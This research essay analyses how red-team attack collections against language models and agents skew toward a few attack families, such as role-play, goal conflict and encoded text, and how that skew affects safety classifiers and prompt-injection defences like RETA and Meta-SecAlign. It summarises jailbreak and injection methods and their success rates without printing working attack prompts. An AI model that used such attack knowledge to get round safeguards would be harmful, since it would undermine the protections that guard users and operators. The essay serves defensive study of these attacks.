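Attacks written mostly by a few people can still span many attack families, since one worker might use many methods. Outsiders cannot easily check this. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic tagged the attacks by technique but did not release the tags.

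Giarrusso and colleagues gave 48 students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian model, and sorted the resulting 1,364 conversations into seven families of attack. Conversations that combined methods received several labels. Role-play and fiction appeared in 51% of conversations. Attacks that set the model's goals against one another appeared in 46%, although they succeeded only 12% of the time. The most successful family gradually fed the model false or harmful material during the conversation. It succeeded 17% of the time, but the students used it in only 15% of conversations.

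The students evidently did not choose attack families by success rate. Familiarity may explain more of their choices, since 240 of the 331 uses of role-play had the model pretend to be a different AI. Keeping only the 185 successful conversations would raise the share with role-play or fiction from 51% to 57% and lower the share with encoded or disguised text from 10% to 7%. In this collection, what people thought of trying shaped the mix of attacks far more than filtering for success would. A team that removed every reward for success might therefore still collect a lopsided set.

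Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a three-week public contest with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. When success is that rare and carries a prize, a participant with a working attack has good reason to adapt it to the next scenario before trying something new. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models, so such reuse could be effective. They also warn that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

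To spread effort across models, the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models ended up with between 130 and 160 attackers. They also limited the benchmark they built from the contest to nine successful attacks per model and scenario, which stops an easy model or scenario from dominating it. Neither measure limits how many of those attacks can use the same method, so all nine could belong to one family.

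### What measures of variety miss

The simplest measure of variety compares wording, which can overstate how varied the attacks are. Dziemian and colleagues removed an attack as a duplicate only if it exactly matched another one for the same model and scenario, so a copy with one changed letter counted as new. Zymet and colleagues' counts of distinct requests and tactics have a milder form of this problem, because two paraphrases of the same request or tactic count as two.

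Embeddings can recognise a paraphrase, but they also reflect subject matter. Two role-play attacks on different subjects may be further apart than a role-play attack and a translated one that ask for the same thing. Damianakis and Psounis tried to correct for this by replacing each injection's goal, names and addresses with placeholders before measuring distances. The ranking of attackers still depended on the embedding model. Samples of 98 successes from the sweep and from PIMiner were about equally varied under one model, but PIMiner's were clearly more varied under the other. In research that Damianakis and Psounis cite, attackers also inflated such diversity scores by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant openings.

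Averages hide structure as well. Take 100 attacks that form two groups of 50 identical copies, where the groups have nothing in common. The average similarity between two attacks is about 0.5. It is also 0.5 for 100 attacks that are all different but each half-similar to every other. The Vendi score, which Damianakis and Psounis also report, separates the two cases. It estimates the effective number of distinct items as

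VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities divided by the number of items. The two groups of copies score 2, and the 100 different attacks score about 19.

Labelling attacks by technique comes closest to measuring attack families, and it makes coverage easy to state. But coverage counts a family as present after one example. If a dataset of 1,000 attacks has 991 from one family and one from each of nine others, it covers all ten. He and colleagues therefore also report evenness, defined as

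H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K,

where pₖ is the share of successes in category k and K is the number of categories. H is 1 when every category is equally common and 0 when there is only one. For the dataset of 1,000 attacks, it is 0.03.

How evenly attacks are spread depends on what the categories describe. When He and colleagues replaced their attacker model with a weaker one, evenness across harmful consequences dropped from 0.90 to 0.59, but evenness across injection methods stayed at about 0.77. The greater concentration in consequences would matter more for a classifier that monitors an agent's actions than for one that reads incoming text for injections.

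Sample size and labelling rules also affect coverage. The sweep leads PIMiner by 31 techniques to 22, but by only 22.9 to 20.4 when both have 98 successes. In a second benchmark, with eight successes each, PIMiner leads by 16.9 to 8.8. PIMiner's long injections combine about five techniques each, all of which are counted, while the sweep's short ones average fewer than two. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels, but its safety filter blocked about 5% of the requests, so Damianakis and Psounos had to leave out 10% of the AgentDojo scenarios that PIMiner had broken and 5% of those broken by Climbing the Hill.

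How varied a set of attacks looks can depend on the taxonomy used to classify it. Climbing the Hill covers all six classes and so looks as varied as the sweep, but it covers only 29% of the 132 sub-techniques, compared with 59% for the sweep. Wang and colleagues sorted PIMiner's attacks into seven strategies, while Damianakis and Psounis found 22 techniques in the attacks from their own run of it. Damianakis and Psounis also created the taxonomy that guides the sweep, which gives the sweep an advantage when they score it with the same taxonomy. They labelled every attack from its text alone to reduce this problem, but an attacker built on a different taxonomy might still do better on its own list and worse on theirs. No taxonomy can show that a set is missing a family of attacks that nobody has described.

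A family may also be missing because it does not work. Of the 132 sub-techniques, 54 appear in none of the sweep's successes. Some may be useless against Qwen3.6-35B. Others may have come too late in the order, since the sweep stops at the first success in each scenario and tries most forms of disguised text near the end. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of the failed attempts, which a dataset of only successes lacks.

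## What a classifier learns from an uneven sample of attacks

Errors in a red team's estimated success rates do not pass directly into a classifier. A classifier learns from texts labelled harmful or acceptable, and the correct label for a text does not depend on how the team collected it. If an attack family succeeds 40% of the time but the team recorded 20%, its attacks should still be labelled harmful. An uneven mix of attack families does not make any label wrong either.

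Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. The mix of inputs differs between training and use, but the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. Ordinary training can cope with this well. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies the standard method, maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The paper assumes a well-specified model, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule exactly. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, no other method can beat maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, even though maximum likelihood ignores the difference between the two mixes.

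Uneven sampling therefore produces tunnel-vision bias only when another problem is also present. The classifier may see few or no examples of an attack family, it may be too simple to fit every family at once, or it may learn to treat the style of the most common family as a sign of harm.

### Average and worst-case risk

How much a weak spot matters depends on how often attackers use it once the classifier is in service. If sₖ is family k's share of the attacks and mₖ is its miss rate, the share of its attacks that the classifier fails to flag, then

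overall miss rate = Σ sₖ mₖ.

*Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) uses the same sum for any population made up of groups. The table shows this sum for an invented example with five attack families. The last two columns multiply each family's share by its miss rate.

| Family | Share of collected attacks | Share in deployment | Miss rate | Misses, collected mix | Misses, deployment mix |
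|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 2% | 1.60% | 0.60% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% | 6% | 0.72% | 1.50% |
| 3 | 5% | 20% | 15% | 0.75% | 3.00% |
| 4 | 2% | 15% | 35% | 0.70% | 5.25% |
| 5 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.50% | 5.00% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 4.27% | 15.35% |

The same classifier misses 4.27% of attacks in the collected mix and 15.35% in deployment. Families 4 and 5 make up 3% of the collection but account for two thirds of the misses in deployment.

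A developer who looked only at the collected attacks would also choose the wrong family to fix. Halving family 1's miss rate would lower the overall miss rate by 0.8 points on the collected attacks but by only 0.3 points in deployment. Halving family 5's miss rate would lower it by only 0.25 points on the collected attacks but by 2.5 points in deployment.

Both totals are averages, but an attacker can choose which family to use. Someone who discovers that family 5 is the weakest spot can use only that family, and the classifier will then miss 50% of their attacks. An attacker who doesn't know this can try one attack from each of the five families. If the outcomes are independent, at least one gets past the classifier 75% of the time, although a developer can cut this search short by suspending users after a few flagged messages. The average is a reasonable guide to the harm from a large group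 of people with settled habits, but the worst family matters more when the attackers are few and determined.

### Too few examples, or none

The most obvious reason for family 5's high miss rate is a shortage of examples. Rolf and colleagues model the error on a group as

error on family k ≈ σₖ² / nₖᵖ + τₖ² / n^q + δₖ,

where nₖ is the number of training examples from that family and n is the number from all families together. The first term shrinks as the classifier sees more of the family itself. The second shrinks as it sees more data of any kind, and δₖ is the error that no amount of data removes. The exponents p and q set how fast the two terms fall. If p is ½, the first term is about three times as large with 100 examples as with 1,000.

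Each extra attack in the training set reduces error most for families with few attacks, so matching the deployment shares is not ideal even for a developer who cares only about average error. Rolf and colleagues showed that, when all groups are equally hard to learn, the training mix with the lowest average error gives small groups more than their share of the population. If p is ½ and only the first term varies with the mix, the best training set for the example would draw about 13% of its attacks from family 5, which makes up 10% of attacks in deployment and 1% of the collection.

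The theorem on maximum likelihood also puts a price on uneven data. Ge and colleagues bound the error by a quantity proportional to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how much an average example reveals about the model's parameters, I_S in the training mix and I_T in deployment. If each family has one parameter of its own and examples from one family reveal nothing about the others, the trace, Tr, is the sum over families of deployment share divided by training share. This sum is 5 when the two mixes match and about 24 for the collected mix in the table, so the uneven collection needs almost five times as many examples for the same guarantee. Family 5 alone contributes 10 of the 24.

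As a family's training share approaches zero, its contribution to that sum grows without limit. At zero, the training data contain no examples of the family (in statistical terms, they have no support there), and reweighting the other examples cannot make up for that. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that when a sampling rule never selects part of the data, the estimated average loss is too low by exactly the amount that part contributes, even after correcting for uneven sampling everywhere else. In the example, an estimate from a collection without family 5 would miss 5 of the 15.35 percentage points.

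More training on other attacks can make a classifier better or worse at detecting a family of attacks it has never seen, depending on how it extrapolates. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) studied this in anomaly detectors, which flag unusual items such as digital fraud and structural defects. It compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on a limited set of labelled anomalies. The added anomalies improved detection of some test anomalies and worsened detection of others. The study used image, satellite and radio-spectrum data, so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how often it occurs with attacks on language models.

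Extra attack data could make a classifier worse at detecting an unseen family of attacks if it brings that family's scores closer to those of harmless texts. Developers typically set the classifier's threshold to limit the share of harmless texts it flags, say to 5%. Suppose that the scores of harmless texts and of the unseen family follow bell curves of the same width. If the unseen family's average is two standard deviations above the harmless average, the classifier catches 64% of that family's attacks. If training on other families reduces this gap to one standard deviation, the classifier catches only 26%, while still flagging 5% of harmless texts.

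### A model too simple for every family

The guarantee for maximum likelihood no longer holds if no setting of the parameters fits every family. For example, a filter that uses only a single cut-off on message length can flag either everything longer than the cut-off or everything shorter. If attacks from family 1 are long, those from family 5 are short and harmless messages fall in between, the filter can catch only one of the two families. Trained on 80 attacks from family 1 for each one from family 5, it will flag long messages, however many more attacks are added in the same proportions.

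*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the data grow, the fitted model approaches the best available approximation for the training mix. If the model cannot represent the true rule, this approximation may differ from the best one for the deployment mix.

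A more flexible model can get closer to the true rule everywhere, so the mix of training examples matters less. The problem is therefore most likely in small, cheap filters that a developer runs on every message, and less likely in a classifier built from a large language model. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are close enough to well-specified for their theorem to be relevant. Gogolashvili and colleagues are more cautious, because even flexible models have limits. A model built from smooth functions, for example, cannot exactly match a rule with sudden jumps. The rule for what counts as harmful may well have such jumps, since changing one word can make an ordinary request dangerous.

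### Style as a stand-in for harm

A classifier can also fail by learning too simple a rule. Suppose family 1 consists of role-play attacks, so 80% of the harmful training examples are role-play, but only 1% of the harmless ones are. A classifier that flagged all role-play and nothing else would catch 80% of the attacks in its training data with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In deployment, it would catch only 30% of attacks, because role-play makes up 30% of them. If one message in 1,000 is an attack and 1% of harmless messages are still role-play, it would flag about 33 harmless messages for every attack it caught.

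Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It causes both false alarms and misses, and adding more data from the same source only makes it look more reliable. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) gives a simple example using coloured images of handwritten digits, where red digits, and the digit one, counted as normal. A classifier trained to separate these from anomalies that were all blue became biased towards treating blue as the mark of an anomaly and did not generalise to other colours.

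Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence in *False Sense of Security* that probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, learn shortcuts. They trained each probe on a set of harmful questions and a set of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same two sets, but detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections.

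The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests as innocent ones with the same grammar and length. Probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless texts. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the harmless versions in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. Alarming words also led to errors. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions containing words such as "kill", as in killing a computer process.

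The experiment did not compare attack families. Its harmful and harmless texts came from separate collections, so a classifier could easily learn the shortcut of telling them apart by style. A basic program that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original sets. A larger classifier might learn something deeper from the same data, but training would put little pressure on it to do so if style alone separated the two classes. A red-team dataset dominated by one family has the same weakness if the developer pairs it with ordinary user messages. Adding harmless examples in the style of the attacks would remove the shortcut, even if the mix of attacks stayed the same.

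### Keeping only the successes

A dataset can become lopsided even if the red team spread its effort fairly widely. When a developer keeps only successful attacks, each family's share of the dataset depends on its share of the attempts, tₖ, multiplied by the probability that the target model fails, fₖ:

share of successes = tₖ fₖ / Σ tⱼ fⱼ,

where the sum runs over all families j. The next table gives one set of attempts and failure rates that would produce the collected shares in the five-family example.

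| Family | Share of attempts | Target's failure rate | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.4% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 40% | 12% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 8.8% | 5% | 1% |

The team devoted almost 9% of its attempts to family 5, close to that family's 10% share in deployment, but the filter reduced family 5 to 1% of the dataset. If the team had tried all five families equally often, family 1 would still supply 44% of the successes and family 5 less than 4%. The filter skews the sample within each family too. For example, of the role-play attacks the team tried, it keeps mainly the versions that this particular target handles badly.

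As long as the target stays the same, the classifier's miss rates overstate the danger, because an attack causes harm only if it gets past the classifier and defeats the target. If the two are independent within each family, only 2.3% of attacks in deployment do both. By this measure the worst family is family 4, at 3.5%. The classifier misses half of the attacks from family 5, but so few of them work on the target that only 2.5% cause harm.

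A new target can remove that protection. If it failed against 40% of attacks from family 5, one in five attacks from that family would cause harm, and the stored attacks would give the classifier very little to learn from.

Active learning has a similar problem when examples selected for one model are reused to train its successor. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell et al., 2018) found that successors trained on such examples did not consistently outperform those trained on a random sample.

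Filtering out failed attacks also removes useful harmless examples for a classifier that reads the target's replies. A failed attack often ends in a refusal, so its transcript combines an attacker's style with a harmless answer. Without such transcripts, nearly every training conversation in that style is harmful, and the classifier can learn to flag the style instead of the harm. Llama Guard's mix of cooperative and refusing replies helps avoid this, because the attacker's prompt alone doesn't determine the reply's label.

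### Learners that never look in the right place

Research on active learning offers closer precedents for a learner that neglects a region and stays wrong about it. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) describes points in four groups along a line. The leftmost and rightmost groups each hold 45% of the points, all negative on the left and all positive on the right. Between them are two groups with 5% each. The one nearer the left end is entirely positive. The other, in the middle of the line, is negative in its left half and positive in its right half.

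The learner chooses a single cut-off and labels everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive. It starts with a few random points, then repeatedly requests the label of the point closest to its current cut-off. With ten random points, there is a 35% chance that all ten come from the two large groups. The cut-off then falls in the middle group, and so does every point whose label is requested later. The learner settles on the centre of that group and labels the small positive group negative, for an error of 5%.

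A cut-off to the left of the small positive group would misclassify only the negative half of the middle group, an error of 2.5%. The learner never finds this cut-off, "even with infinitely many labels", because it never asks for a label from the group it misclassifies. Random sampling would eventually correct the mistake. The learner misclassifies everything in the neglected group, although its overall error is only 5%.

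No single cut-off can fit all four groups, so the problem is partly that the model is too simple. A more flexible model could fit them, but it would still need at least one label from the neglected group to do so. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta describes learners that avoid this problem by keeping track of every plausible cut-off, not just the best one. If the first labels come from the two large groups, every cut-off between those groups remains plausible. Some of these cut-offs classify the small positive group as positive and others classify it as negative, so the learner selects a point there to label.

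A red team has more trouble finding what it has overlooked than an active learner does. Active learning usually selects from a pool of existing texts, and the neglected group is in that pool. A red team has to invent an attack before anyone can label it, so it has no list of unlabelled examples to search for the attacks it has missed.

The same failure occurs with real documents, where researchers call it the missed cluster effect. *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen, 2006) concludes that there is no general and efficient way to remove the bias of an actively chosen training set and identify which classes a classifier has learned. *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007) reports that after 100 rounds of active learning on a collection of Reuters news stories,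 about a third of the relevant documents were in clusters the learner had missed.

For one news category, coded GVIO, a classifier trained over 200 rounds of labelling found 54% of the relevant stories. Training on every available label raised this to 77%, though some of the difference could reflect the much larger training set. When Velipasaoglu and colleagues kept the number of rounds the same but steered the later ones towards documents that shared characteristic terms with those already labelled, the classifier found about 69%. Poor selection therefore explains much of the gap in this category. But GVIO was one of the categories that improved most, and the average relative gain across 43 categories was only 5.1%.

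The original GVIO classifier was correct on 83% of the stories it flagged, which would have given its users little cause for concern. But a classifier can miss whole clusters of relevant documents without raising any false alarms.

Confidence scores may not expose the problem either. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, trained learners to recognise two kinds of name in text, one common and one rare. They built one test collection in which the two kinds never shared a sentence, and gave the learner a starting set with no names. When it selected individual words to label, it ignored the rare kind for more than 4,000 words. It misclassified those names with high confidence, so it did not select them for labelling. Eventually it picked a few by accident, mistaking them for uncertain examples of the common kind, and then improved quickly. A developer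 who had stopped earlier would have had a classifier that worked reasonably well on the common names and not at all on the rare ones.

### The case for generalisation

All of these examples assume that knowledge of one group does not help much with another. That may be much less true of attack families. A role-play attack and a translated one can contain the same request for dangerous instructions, and a classifier that recognises the request might detect both.

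Tomanek and colleagues found conditions in which the neglect largely disappeared. In a set of biomedical texts, 26% of the sentences that contained a name of the common kind also contained one of the rare kind. A learner that selected whole sentences therefore collected rare names when it selected sentences for their common ones, and the missed class effect was small. Attacks can also bring in neglected families by accident. PIMiner combines several techniques in each injection, so a technique that no one would choose on its own may still appear many times in the data. Tomanek and colleagues also point out that a learner is more likely to discover a neglected class that resembles a familiar one.

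Pretraining is the stronger argument. The Reuters classifiers were linear models that used weighted word counts and had no information about language beyond their labelled documents. A modern safety classifier starts from a language model already trained on large amounts of role-play, foreign languages and coded text. *DEUCE* (2025), a study of active learning with very few initial labels, notes that Schütze and colleagues recommended using more domain knowledge to address missed clusters, and that extracting knowledge from pretrained models fits this advice.

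A third argument is that a model can learn more from difficult examples than from typical ones. The textbook search for a threshold relies on this, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the bias from active selection can even help large neural networks. This only partly supports red-teaming, because an attack that was difficult for the target may be easy for the classifier.

The mathematics allows either outcome. In the bound from Ge and colleagues, the collected mix carries a penalty because each family has its own parameter. If every family depended on the same parameters, and each example were equally informative about them, the penalty would disappear for any mix. In the formula from Rolf and colleagues, the disagreement is about which term is larger, the one for a family's own examples or the one for all the data.

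How well a classifier's training on harmful requests transfers probably depends on the attack family. It should transfer well to disguises that leave the request readable. It should transfer badly to encoded text that the classifier cannot decode, or to a request spread over many innocent-looking messages when the classifier reads only one at a time. A prompt injection may not contain a request that is harmful in itself, since an instruction to forward an email is harmful only because of who gave it.

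Leaving one family of attacks out of training would show whether families are largely independent or share most of what matters for detection. If they are largely independent, the classifier should miss most attacks from the absent family. More examples of other families should not help, but the first few hundred from the absent family should bring a large improvement. If families share most of what matters, the classifier's miss rate on the absent family should be only slightly higher than on the families in training. That rate should fall as the collection grows, and adding examples from the absent family should make little difference.

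The contrast can be large even when a family is rare rather than absent. Suppose the collection in the five-family example contains 10,000 attacks, 100 of them from family 5, and the developer adds 900 more from that family. If the miss rate for family 5 depends only on the number of examples from that family, with p equal to ½, it drops from 50% to 16%. If it depends only on the size of the whole collection, with q equal to ½, it drops from 50% to 48%. The formula does not extend to a family with no examples, because its first term would be infinite, so only an experiment can determine the miss rate for such a family.

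Such an experiment needs a baseline classifier trained without any red-team attacks, since the results of Ye and colleagues suggest that narrow training could worsen detection of the absent family. It should also vary the mix of other families while keeping the total number of attacks constant. A broader mix will not help with the absent family if families are independent, but it should help if the classifier is relying on a shortcut, because any one style becomes a less reliable sign of harm as the attacks become more varied in style.

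## Experiments that train defences on narrow or broad attack data

The closest test of whether narrow attack data produces a narrow defence hardened the model itself rather than training a separate classifier. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to resist prompt injections while working as an agent. (This is a different group from the one behind ASPIRE.) The pilot study that led to their finished method, RETA, bears most directly on tunnel-vision bias.

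The pilot began with fixed attack templates and added attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. For each case, RL-Hammer writes several injections. An injection earns a reward of 1 if the agent carries out the injected task and still completes the user's task, and 0 otherwise. Training then makes RL-Hammer more likely to write injections like the successful ones. The researchers rewrote the agent's failures as examples of safe behaviour and fine-tuned the agent on these examples.

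RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two templates, Important Messages and Tool Knowledge. After the agent trained on this narrow data, the success rate of a third family, InjecAgent, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. But the average success rate across five fixed families that the researchers had kept out of the template stock, including InjecAgent, fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. The success rate of a stronger attack, which searches for a working injection by repeatedly rewriting its best attempts, fell from 57.5% to 40.0%.

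The average makes the defender look better than it is, because the five families include Important Messages and Tool Knowledge, the two templates that RL-Hammer settled on. He et al. had left both out of the fixed training attacks, but an attacker that can write anything can rediscover them. With an average of 19.6%, the five success rates add up to 98 points. InjecAgent accounts for 30.7 of these, leaving 67.3 for the other four families. If training had stopped Important Messages and Tool Knowledge completely, the remaining two families would average about 34%, compared with 36% before training. Nearly all of the improvement would then be on attacks that the defender had in effect trained on.

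The truth is probably less extreme. In a later experiment by the same group, attacks from ChatInject, one of those last two families, succeeded between 20% and 25% of the time against defenders trained on RL-Hammer's attacks, compared with 46.2% against the untrained model. The two tests may have used different cases, but the gap suggests that some protection carried over to a family outside the cluster.

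Some of the improvement may also reflect lost ability. The trained agent completed only 49.5% of ordinary tasks with no attack present, down from 61.9%, and an agent that is worse at every task will also carry out fewer injected ones. If its success at injected tasks had fallen in the same proportion, the average for the five families would have dropped from 33.3% to about 27%, roughly half of the actual fall. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, warn against mistaking a model's inability to follow instructions for security. They also report that Google DeepMind hardened its Gemini models without a noticeable loss on other tasks, so training on attacks does not have to cause the damage seen in the pilot.

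The rise for InjecAgent is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the agent had become less capable. But the rise is small, from 108 to 129 successful attacks in 420 cases. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of 11. The real uncertainty could be larger or smaller, because both runs used the same cases and those cases reuse the same 97 user tasks. Successes for the search-based attack fell from 23 to 16, but it ran on only 40 cases. These were cases that He and colleagues had picked because the untrained model was already vulnerable on them, so almost any change to the model would look like an improvement.

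The pilot also lacks a control that would show whether narrow data caused the rise. Damianakis and Psounis attribute the rise to adding the clustered attacks to adversarial training. But 25.7% is InjecAgent's success rate against the undefended model, so the pilot compares adversarial training with no training. Isolating the effect of RL-Hammer's attacks would require a second agent, fine-tuned in the same way on only the fixed templates.

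### Rewarding the attacker for variety

He and colleagues next compared two versions of the attacker. One earned rewards only for success, while the other also earned them for using strategies that its record of earlier attacks did not explain well. Each run had five phases of 50 training steps. After every phase, the researchers trained a fresh defender on that phase's attacks and tested it against ChatInject. They also scored how familiar the attacks were, from 0 to 1, by using a language model to judge how well a fixed list of known strategies explained them.

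| Attacker's reward | Familiarity, first phase | Familiarity, last phase | ChatInject success, first phase | ChatInject success, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20% | 25% |
| Success and variety | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50% | 20% |

Within each run, the results changed in the direction expected from tunnel-vision bias. As the success-only attacker repeated itself more, its attacks produced slightly weaker defenders, while the other attacker's attacks became more varied and produced much stronger ones.

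The comparison between the two runs is less convincing. They began 30 points apart, and most of the second run's fall from 50% to 20% only closed that gap. At the end, the defenders differed by 5 points. All four success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a small test. If the test used the same 40 cases as the search-based attack, the final gap and the first run's rise are two cases each, and only the second run's fall, from 20 successes to 8, is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of cases.

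Familiarity does not explain the starting gap either. The first-phase attacks were almost equally familiar in both runs, yet ChatInject attacks succeeded against the resulting defenders 20% of the time in one run and 50% in the other. A 20% success rate also appears twice in the table, once with fairly familiar attacks and once with much less familiar ones. Something besides variety must therefore affect these defenders. One possibility is the number of successful attacks in each phase, since an attacker that tries unfamiliar strategies may succeed less often at first and so produce fewer training examples. Another is random variation in training, which several runs per attacker would reveal.

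### The same attacks with a different lesson

The largest improvement in the pilot came from changing the safe examples while keeping the attacks the same. He and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with safe examples that included reasoning about whether the agent's next action followed from the user's request. Average attack success across the five fixed families dropped from 19.6% to 4.2%. The table compares this result with those of several other defenders they tested on the same model.

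| Training | Five fixed families | Search-based attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed templates, reinforcement learning | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Fixed templates and RL-Hammer, fine-tuning | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| The same, with reasoning | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Varied red-team attacks, reinforcement learning | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
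| Full RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 3.5% | 25.0% | 64.9% |

Reasoning about the user's request helps because the agent then judges instructions by their purpose rather than their style. An attacker can keep rewording an injection but cannot change what the user asked for, so an agent that checks its actions against the request doesn't need to have seen the wording before. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be to give it the user's request as well as the text to be checked. A classifier that reads only an incoming email has to judge the email's instructions by how they look, which makes the mix of attacks in its training data matter more.

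Adaptive collection does well in this table. Training on fixed templates alone left the average at 26.0%, while training on attacks found by a search brought it to 4.2%. The fixed templates were weak, succeeding against the undefended model between 6% and 17% of the time, so the defender could learn little from them. A search for successes has a real advantage over a short list written in advance because it supplies attacks that defeat the model. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from variety, because the searched attacks were also stronger and may have been more numerous. The table lacks the most informative comparison, which would apply the same reinforcement learning to attacks from a search with no reward for variety.

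Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The fine-tuned agent with reasoning and the agent trained on varied attacks have the same average, 4.19% before rounding, and completed the same share of user tasks under those attacks, 51.2%, though their other results differ. The matching figures could be a coincidence, or one pair could be a copying error.

Meta-SecAlign fits the hypothesis poorly. Its predecessor, SecAlign, trained on only two simple types of attack, according to Damianakis and Psounis, and He et al. criticise this line of defences for relying on a few hand-written templates. Yet Meta-SecAlign reduced the average attack success rate across the five families to 3.5%, and no family succeeded more than 4.5% of the time. Narrow attack data therefore produced a defence about equally strong against several kinds of attack. Like the reasoning examples, this training focuses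 on how the agent should respond, since it rewards the model for preferring the user's instruction to the injected one.

The search-based attack still broke Meta-SecAlign in 10 of 40 cases, compared with 3 for full RETA. In other work that Damianakis and Psounis cite, adaptive attackers defeated Meta-SecAlign at least 95% of the time. A search can reach wordings that no fixed family contains, so a defence may generalise well from one list of families to another and still be weak against someone who keeps trying. Broader data might help against such attackers, but RETA and Meta-SecAlign differ in too many ways to attribute the seven-case gap to the data.

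RETA also did well on two other sets of agent tasks, where attacks succeeded 9.1% and 0.1% of the time, compared with 16.2% and 4.2% for Meta-SecAlign. But RETA had been trained on several of the five attack families in the first set, so that result mainly shows that the defence generalises to new tasks and tools, rather than to new kinds of attack.

### Jailbreaks, a story classifier and ordinary language tasks

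Earlier work on jailbreaks used much narrower training data. *HarmBench* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard set of jailbreak tests and a model hardened by adversarial training against a single attack method. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the training protected least against attacks unlike that one. This establishes that protection can be specific to a family of attacks. Few red teams would collect such narrow data, however, and the result does not establish that the milder imbalance of an ordinary red-team collection has the same effect.

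*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2025) tested breadth more directly, treating jailbreaks as combinations of reusable skills. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the study found that resistance to unseen attacks improved as the training attacks covered more skills, with the size of the training set held fixed. That control matters because a broad collection is usually also a large one. Dabas and colleagues also found that later attacks often reuse and recombine the skills of earlier ones. If so, a collection that covers the old skills evenly could protect against many later attacks. However, the researchers chose the level of coverage themselves, so the study does not show how much coverage would shrink if attacks were collected by searching for successes. It also tested hardened models rather than classifiers.

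Redwood Research trained a separate classifier on adversarial data in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2022). The classifier read continuations of short stories and had to reject any in which a person came to harm. Contractors searched for harmful passages that it accepted, sometimes using software that suggested edits, and the researchers retrained it on those passages. Afterwards, contractors took longer to find new failures, and the classifier did no worse on ordinary text.

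The contractors who tested the retrained classifier worked in much the same way as those who had supplied its training data. The result is good evidence that training a classifier on the failures attackers find can strengthen it against the methods they used. It does not show how well the classifier would have performed against a method that none of the contractors used. The contractors also attacked the classifier itself, so every successful attack was a text it misclassified, whereas an attack that succeeds against a chatbot or agent may not fool a classifier.

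The best controlled comparison of adversarial with ordinary data comes from question answering. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial question sets, but worse on a varied set of questions from other sources. Random assignment rules out the possibility that more skilful writers chose the harder task. The result is consistent with tunnel-vision bias, at least when the model under attack isn't updated.

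*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022), by Wallace and colleagues, reports evidence in favour of adaptive collection. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Over many rounds, workers wrote examples to fool a model, which the researchers retrained after each round. Models trained on this data made fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on examples for the same task from workers who had no model to fool. The adversarial examples were also more varied.

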